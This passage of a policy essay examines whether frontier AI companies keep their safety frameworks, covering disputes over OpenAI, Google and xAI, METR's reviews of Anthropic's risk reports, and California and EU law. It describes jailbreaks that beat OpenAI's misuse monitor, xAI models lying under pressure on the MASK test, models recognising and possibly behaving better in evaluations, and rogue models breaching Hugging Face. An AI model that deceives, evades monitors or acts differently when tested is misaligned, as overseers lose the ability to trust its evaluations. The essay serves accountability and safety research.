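The framework gives this reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table, though in the column on risk rather than the one on safeguards. It introduces the concern that a model that is skilled at hacking and can act on its own might escape OpenAI's controls. A second table lists a misalignment report as a possible response when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category.

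The best evidence for OpenAI is that ailabwatch, one of its critics, found the text ambiguous in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, when OpenAI had nothing to gain from the ambiguity. It wrote that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but that they might also depend on autonomy and that "it's not clear". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said in February 2026 that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

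An appendix to the same document weakens OpenAI's defence. It lists several arguments the company can use to meet the misalignment requirement. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, with test results as the suggested evidence. So lack of autonomy looks more like something OpenAI has to demonstrate than a reason for skipping the requirement.

OpenAI could not convincingly show that its model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a public test of work at a computer's command line. According to the card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That doesn't prove the model could complete a whole attack without direction, but it is now harder to be confident that it couldn't.

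OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It could not rule out that the model was High for cybersecurity, so it treated it as High and added safeguards against misuse. On autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it accepted a lack of evidence as sufficient reason to go without safeguards.

OpenAI had time to clarify the rule. It wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was preparing "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cybersecurity ability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) dates this statement to 10 December, eight weeks before the release. Yet OpenAI explained its reading of the clause only in the system card released with the model.

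Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and by that standard OpenAI would probably lose. Its defence makes an honest misunderstanding plausible but doesn't show that the company met its own requirement. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some experts again doubted whether the company had properly implemented these safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI had promised in February to make the clause more explicit in a future version of the framework, but it had apparently still not published that version by early December.

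### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the older tests

On 12 February, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 with enhanced reasoning. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract symbols, and the updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent.

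The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations", which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document like a system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that people had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

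This is an inference from timing and test scores, and Google's account contradicts it. Comparing the two scores also overstates what changed on 12 February, because one is for the updated Deep Think and the other is for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, not the previous Deep Think. A better score on abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous.

Still, Google's first answer is weak even if Deep Think did run on the older model. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much performance has improved, and a company can improve performance substantially without replacing the underlying model. If the improvement was material, the old evaluations were not enough.

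The second answer could be a complete defence. The quoted clause calls for evaluations but does not mention publishing them, so Google may have done everything it promised if it ran the additional tests before the launch and they covered the dangers in its framework. Outsiders can't tell from Google's reply, which gave neither the date nor the content of those tests. The charge is therefore unproven, but that helps Google less than it might seem, since only Google has the evidence that could clear it.

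Google had been more cautious with the first version. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, it held Deep Think back for further safety testing.

### xAI's limit on lying

In the third case, xAI (2025) set a numerical condition for deploying its models. Its framework of 20 August 2025 required a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test that first asks a model a question neutrally to establish its belief, then pressures it to lie. The model counts as dishonest on a question if it has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure.

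Six days later, xAI published the model card for a new coding model, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, and released the model anyway. *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) does not mention the limit, but it explains why the score did not worry xAI. The model was for coding, and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. It was also weaker than Grok 4, an earlier xAI model, in skills that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. xAI thought its safety training might have contributed to the high score, because it taught the model to answer every request that had no clear criminal purpose, presumably including requests to say something false.

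Part of this is reasonable, since a company could sensibly decide that MASK is the wrong test for a coding model. xAI ran MASK on the model as a chatbot, without the tools it would use for coding, so the result may reveal little about how honestly the model reports on its work to a programmer.

But xAI had made no exception for coding models, or for weak ones. In the model card, xAI acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat, and gives this as the reason for running the usual tests. The limit also appears in the framework's section on loss of control, where exempting a coding model is odd because a model that edits files and runs programs has more opportunity to act on a deception than one that only talks. AI Lab Watch, the watchdog that first pointed out the violation, makes the same objection in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and calls the 50 percent limit itself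 "comically bad".

xAI had a better textual defence that it didn't use. The framework's introduction describes thresholds that the company "may utilize", which could mean that none of them is binding. That would excuse the release, but only by making every number in the document optional.

This is the clearest violation of the three, and xAI's defence is the weakest, because it explains why the company thought the release was safe but doesn't address whether the release met the condition. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". This is a little unfair, since xAI published the score that revealed the violation. It was less open about its other numerical limit, under which a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry. The model card reports that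 the model refused every request in a broader test of serious crimes, but gives no result for the internal set.

Later models came closer to the limit on lying. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* page lists a dishonesty rate of 47 percent with reasoning on and 63 percent with it off, so the model meets the limit only with reasoning on. The framework doesn't specify which setting counts. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, according to Gallagher. The limit may have begun to influence how xAI trained its models, although two results just under it are weak evidence for that. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company was using a modified version of MASK by April 2026, so newer scores are harder to compare with the original limit.

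### The promises companies kept

OpenAI met other parts of the rule it was accused of breaking. Its framework requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases a High model to the public, and GPT-5.3-Codex had several. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, checked prompts and answers with a two-stage monitor, and asked people who often sought high-risk help to verify their identity. OpenAI also gave early access to the American testing body and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

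The testing was serious, and OpenAI published the embarrassing results. One group of testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample request. The British institute took only about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 78 percent of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests when given up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI went ahead, arguing that jailbreaks were hard to find and that its monitoring would catch people who used them. Others may disagree about whether that was good enough.

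The White House study also found that companies had kept some promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and all except Apple listed inappropriate uses. The eight companies whose models produce sound or images averaged 84 percent on marking that output as AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let a US government institute test their models directly, and both had red-teamed for every kind of risk the commitments named.

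Companies would have done some of this without any pledge because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they have an obvious commercial reason to describe their models' capabilities. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws brings in fewer customers, and companies averaged 34 percent on that commitment, with eight scoring zero. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

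On this evidence, companies seem to keep promises to test, publish and add protections more reliably than promises that could delay a release. The most important exception is OpenAI's decision to slow its work on Astra in August 2026. A count of broken promises also leaves out those that companies withdrew before they could break them, such as Anthropic's duty to pause.

### Nobody to settle a dispute

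In the three disputed cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its rule meant. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. xAI stated that its score raised no serious concerns. Google decided that an old set of evaluations still applied.

These decisions may all have been sincere. A team that has spent months on a model and believes it is safe will naturally prefer a reading of the rules that allows its release. Someone with no stake in the release might still have agreed with OpenAI about autonomy, or with xAI about coding models, but neither company had to consult such a person.

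Outsiders could object only after the companies had released their models. The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch based their cases against OpenAI and xAI on documents that the companies published with the models. California's attorney general can also act on a violation of SB 53 only after it happens, and his office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating OpenAI.

The arrangement also rewards the wrong habits, because a company that mainly wanted to avoid accusations would learn to write looser rules and publish fewer results. xAI looks worst of the three because it set a numerical limit and then published a number that exceeded it. OpenAI could dispute the accusation more easily because its clause was vaguer, and its critics relied heavily on what it had admitted about its monitoring and tests. Google disclosed the least about its tests and is the hardest to prove wrong.

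## Who can check a company's safety claims?

Only Google has the evidence that could settle the dispute over Deep Think, and outsiders are in a similar position with most safety claims. A company publishes a conclusion, such as that a risk is low, and decides how much of the evidence to share, so everyone else has to judge how far to believe the conclusion from what the company has released.

### From a test to a public claim

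Before a company makes a safety claim, someone designs a test, runs it, interprets the results, decides what to do about them and chooses what to publish. The company controls every step unless it lets someone else take part.

| Step | Who usually controls it | What an outsider usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | The company, sometimes with specialist testers | A short description |
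| Running it | The company, sometimes with outside testers | A score |
| Interpreting the results | The company's own experts | The argument and part of the evidence |
| Deciding what to do | The company's leaders | The decision, once they have made it |
| Publishing | The company | Whatever is left after redactions |

In the invented biology example, an outsider would probably read that volunteers using the model got 58 percent of the steps right. The outsider would not know whether the company had tried two other harmless organisms first and reported only the lowest score, or whether one of its own biologists thought the graders had been too strict.

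The public may not learn of faults in a company's safeguards unless the company reports them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of the filters (classifiers) that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. It also revised its earlier view of that risk, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public learned of the gap only because Anthropic reported it.

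Anthropic deserves some credit for its openness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that the company disclosed much that it could have withheld, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. But a company that had the same problems and disclosed less would have looked safer.

### METR's review of the August report

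The same August report is the best example so far of what an outside reviewer can add. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that its models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably stop most harm that misaligned models might attempt. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, but this is hard to count as an independent check because Claude is one of the models being assessed.

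On 20 October, three METR researchers published their own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the company's reasoning and see some of what it had left out of the public version, but they had to take its account of the tests largely on trust.

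Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. The rating applied only to the models Anthropic had in July, and if a model is safe because it is too weak to carry out a catastrophic plan, each more capable model needs a new argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is compatible with agreeing on the rating, because someone can believe the risk was low for reasons that don't depend on the quality of the report's methods.

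The withheld material made the reviewers less confident in Anthropic's safeguards. It included examples that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, with no way of knowing it.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR says the company's comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. That speaks well of Anthropic, although readers would never have heard of a review it had vetoed.

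METR had been harsher about an earlier report. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

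An outsider with only the public summary could hardly have caught the miscounted answer. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so a review can improve a company's evidence even when it doesn't change the conclusion.

### A factor of two

The most telling difference between a public and a private version concerns how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public August report, Anthropic estimated that it had done so considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

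Anthropic's public report described an acceleration of "less than two". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but Anthropic's policy imposes extra duties when the pace of progress doubles, and readers of the public report could not tell how close the company was to that threshold.

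METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research.

METR had much better access this time, including to extensive private data beyond the report, but the public saw little of that data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and say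 whether its findings depended on that material.

Anthropic's reason is fair, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors go faster too. It is also convenient, since the same details are valuable trade secrets. Either way, giving a reviewer better access can leave the public more dependent on the reviewer's word. The lightweight October review had no redactions, while readers of the much deeper November review had to take most of its best evidence on trust.

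### Who picks the reviewer, and what the reviewer may publish

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has the most detailed rules on external review that any leading company has published. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers must know how tests of AI models can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

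The policy lets Anthropic withhold more from the public than from the reviewer. Anthropic may cut material from the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, prevent the spread of dangerous information or protect privacy, and this list is explicitly incomplete. It may withhold material from the reviewer only for legal reasons. In return, the reviewer must not publish confidential details such as a model's size and cost, but may otherwise publish any criticism, including of how Anthropic handled the review. The reviewer also judges whether the public redactions were reasonable.

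These are good rules, but they have two weaknesses. The first is that the outside review comes after the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and decide how to act on it before it goes to the board and the Trust. The reviewer receives the report within a week after that and has 30 days to comment. A reviewer can embarrass Anthropic over a decision but cannot stop it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

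The other is the trigger for review. As the section on Anthropic's rewrite described, review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. In August the company thought its models had not, so the rule did not apply, but METR found it plausible that they had. The duty to bring in a reviewer therefore depends on the company's own answer to the question that most needs review. The Trust can reduce this problem because it can now ask for a review of any report.

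Williams and Freund complained that, under an earlier version of these rules, Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". They accepted the company's point that there were no established review organisations, but thought a promise to work with such organisations would have encouraged people to set them up.

Anthropic took a step towards independent checks in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its right to veto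 what the team publishes but can still demand redactions.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four companies took part voluntarily.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

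Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's later reviews weaken part of the criticism. METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate and pointed out that the company's public wording obscured a figure of 1.97, which an organisation that wanted mainly to please Anthropic would not have done. But the point about ties is still a good one. Anthropic's rules would exclude a reviewer who shared a flat with one of its employees, but not one who was a close friend of an employee or worked down the corridor from them. Accountants' rules are stricter because outsiders can't tell when friendship has softened a judgement.

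The point about access is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR if the findings became damaging enough, and the main thing stopping it would be the bad publicity.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. The reviewer's independence would then matter less, and outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks METR came fairly close to this in August with its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, although it did not share its prompts or code. By the same standard, the redacted November assessment fell well short,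 but that was Anthropic's choice, not METR's.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute involving METR. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

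The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might share information that the company's rules protect, sincerely believing that the evaluator needs it. OpenAI has good reasons to control what employees share outside the company, since careless disclosure could expose its security measures or help competitors. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

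Whoever was right, OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to be careful with outside evaluators. Employees can tell an evaluator things the company may not have written down, such as which test everyone distrusts or which result caused an argument. They will do so less readily if they can't tell which conversations are part of their job and which count as misconduct. The company under evaluation decides what counts as misconduct, investigates whether anyone has committed it and sets the punishment.

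Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help. Anthropic has rules for a related problem. Its staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, it promises not to retaliate, and it may not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. But these are the employer's promises, and staff who doubt them would have to rely on whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers.

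### Models that recognise tests

Even with complete access and fearless staff, safety claims would be hard to check because tests are meant to show how a model will behave in ordinary use, and models increasingly recognise when they may be in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment.

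In an invented example, testers run 1,000 trials. The model suspects a test in 960 of them and behaves perfectly in all of those. In the other 40 it suspects nothing and misbehaves half the time. The testers record 20 failures, a rate of 2 percent. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would misbehave in half of all comparable situations.

That is close to the worst case. A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it is being tested, and one that does believe it might behave just as well when nobody is testing. The 96 percent figure is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, but it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic accepts this. It lists as a limitation in its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and it concedes in its policy that AI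 may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Testers could look separately at the trials in which a model showed no suspicion of being tested, but there may be few of these, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down. They can also study its behaviour in real work, which is the most direct evidence but may reveal a serious problem only after it has happened. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's written reasoning, even though models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

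An independent auditor faces this difficulty as much as the company does, because a score can be misleading no matter who runs the test. It also partly explains why METR put more weight on what Anthropic's models could not do than on how well they had behaved, although a model that recognised a test might also hide some of its abilities.

### What an audit could prove

Several people want to turn these scattered reviews into a profession. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier AI companies and work out how to do them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive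 the auditor. These levels would at least let readers distinguish METR's lightweight October review from its deeper one in November.

Gallagher's objection to auditors, that a company can write itself an easy standard, applies at all four levels. A certificate that a company met such a standard might even do harm if customers or lawmakers took it to mean the model was safe.

Cotra worries, more basically, that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and produce new evidence, which could later support shared standards. On this view, METR's calculation of 1.97 was more useful than a certificate would have been.

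The objection is strongest where the auditor would have to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Many useful questions are simpler for an auditor to answer, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, whether its monitoring was switched on, and whether its filters covered the traffic they were supposed to cover. Anthropic already pays for a roughly annual outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures, but that check does not assess how well those procedures worked. A routine inspection of the classifiers might have found the eleven-month gap much sooner, without requiring agreement on how to measure misalignment.

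## Does putting frameworks into law make them binding?

An outside reviewer can embarrass a company that ignores its own framework, but only a public authority can fine it. California and the European Union have each given an authority that power. California lets each company decide almost everything in its framework, while the EU prescribes more of the content.

### What California's law requires

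SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. But a company can describe almost any approach. For instance, it must explain how it uses outside assessors, but it could say that it uses none. Tyler Johnston, who founded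 the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval and can use the new version immediately. The law therefore appears to let a company loosen a rule and release a model under the looser rule before telling the public.

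With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outsiders played. It can do this in a system card. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

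State officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

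The definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

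The law is meant to warn the state about dangerous AI, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the best-known AI accident of the year. No injuries from the breach are publicly known, so probably only the deception rule could have required a report, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that rule applied.

The whistleblower rules are stronger. They protect employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

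However, these rules protect only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. This part of the law does not protect an employee who takes the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October was about communication with METR.

A large developer that violates the publication, reporting or honesty rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a month without promised monitoring could count as one violation or thirty.

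New York and Illinois have similar laws. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident but has no whistleblower protections. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to use third-party evaluators, a provision that lawmakers in California and New York considered and then removed.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and test it, including by attacking it to find flaws.

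The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk. CSIS notes that the EU covers harms that American state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

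The Act states the duties briefly, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

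The Code has changed what companies put in writing. In its compliance framework, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that judgement. It will also decide every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. SB 53 requires neither. Still, OpenAI can leave a report unchanged if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

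More detailed requirements don't guarantee a more demanding framework. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with example wording, blanks to fill in and permission for anyone to copy it. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply with the Code. The template is useful for a company with no safety lawyers, but it also lets a company adopt the expected structure before making any of the difficult decisions.

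### One binding document and one voluntary one

A company that must by law follow its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. If the invented biology company from the first section committed in its legal framework to two weeks of outside attacks on its model, then released the model on day nine, it would break the law. If the framework promised only "appropriate external testing", the company could argue that nine days were appropriate.

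Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance framework and kept its older one as a voluntary policy. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, and AI sabotage and loss of control, and describes tiers of dangerous capability and measures to protect model weights. According to Gallagher, it is significantly thinner than the older Responsible Scaling Policy because it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. She thinks Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments" and expects other companies to do the same.

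OpenAI published its own version, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. Its highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold almost word for word, but the consequences of reaching it are different.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level for cyberattacks | Critical | Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
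| Development at that level | Halt until OpenAI has specified a suitable standard | No explicit duty to halt |
| Release | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Only if the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal compute thresholds | Those covered by Californian or EU law |

The framework OpenAI wrote for the law therefore lacks the duty to halt that mattered so much in the Astra case. It allows OpenAI to approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which only implies that development should otherwise stop. It also doesn't assign particular safeguards to any tier, so Gallagher's criticism of Anthropic's document applies here too.

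In February 2026, in a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project argued that SB 53 had made the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework legally binding. OpenAI has since named the newer document as its framework under Californian law. In it, OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory" and doesn't repeat the specific rule on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. If OpenAI released a similar model today without those safeguards, the Midas Project would find it harder to argue that the company had violated its framework.

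The companies give several reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. It adds in the policy that covering every legal obligation would make the document less focused on the company's most important measures against catastrophe. OpenAI likewise says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further than the law requires.

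These are reasonable explanations. Regulators need details such as which Irish subsidiary is responsible for a model, and those details would clutter a policy meant to guide engineers. A voluntary policy can also cover models that the law doesn't, and it lets a company try a new safeguard without risking a fine if it proves unworkable. But Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept two documents and still put their strictest promises in the binding one, and keeping those promises voluntary gives the companies more freedom to break them.

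SB 53 makes it harder for a company to hide changes to its legally required framework, but doesn't limit what the company can change. If the law had covered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company could still have withdrawn its promise to pause, provided it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days, which it did anyway. When Anthropic presented its compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensured that companies could not abandon their transparency practices "quietly later". It publicly dropped the promise to pause about two months afterwards.

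Voluntary frameworks have some legal force too. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If a company advertises a strict voluntary policy but secretly ignores it, the attorney general could argue that the policy is a misleading statement. OpenAI has made this argument a little easier by stating that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The law's good-faith exception would still protect a company that sincerely misread its own rule, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.3-Codex.

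### What a fine is worth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which equals about eight minutes of revenue at that rate.

Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would then be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

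A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if

chance of being fined × size of the fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose that finishing a required test would delay a release by two weeks and cost Anthropic 1 percent of its revenue over that time. Two weeks' revenue is about $2.6 billion, so the company would gain about $26 million by skipping the test. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so even a certain fine would not offset that gain unless the attorney general proved 26 violations and won the maximum for each. With the largest possible European fine, a 1.3 percent chance of punishment would be enough to offset it.

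Comparing the maximum fines exaggerates the difference, because the Commission has to set a fine that fits the offence. A court finding that a company broke its own safety rules could also drive away customers, help other people sue it and give lawmakers a reason to be stricter. A company that sells to banks and hospitals might fear that finding much more than a $1 million fine.

Gallagher argues that the penalty does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion when she wrote. The penalty is small for a company of that size, but a higher cap alone might not help much, because larger fines give companies a stronger reason to promise very little. In California, where companies write their own frameworks, a $2 billion fine for breaking one might lead more of them to write frameworks that are almost impossible to break. Larger fines make more sense when a law also sets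 minimum requirements, as the EU has tried to do through the Act and the Code.

### Which models the laws cover

Both laws use computing power to decide which models to cover because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Computing power also used to be a fairly good guide to how capable a model would be.
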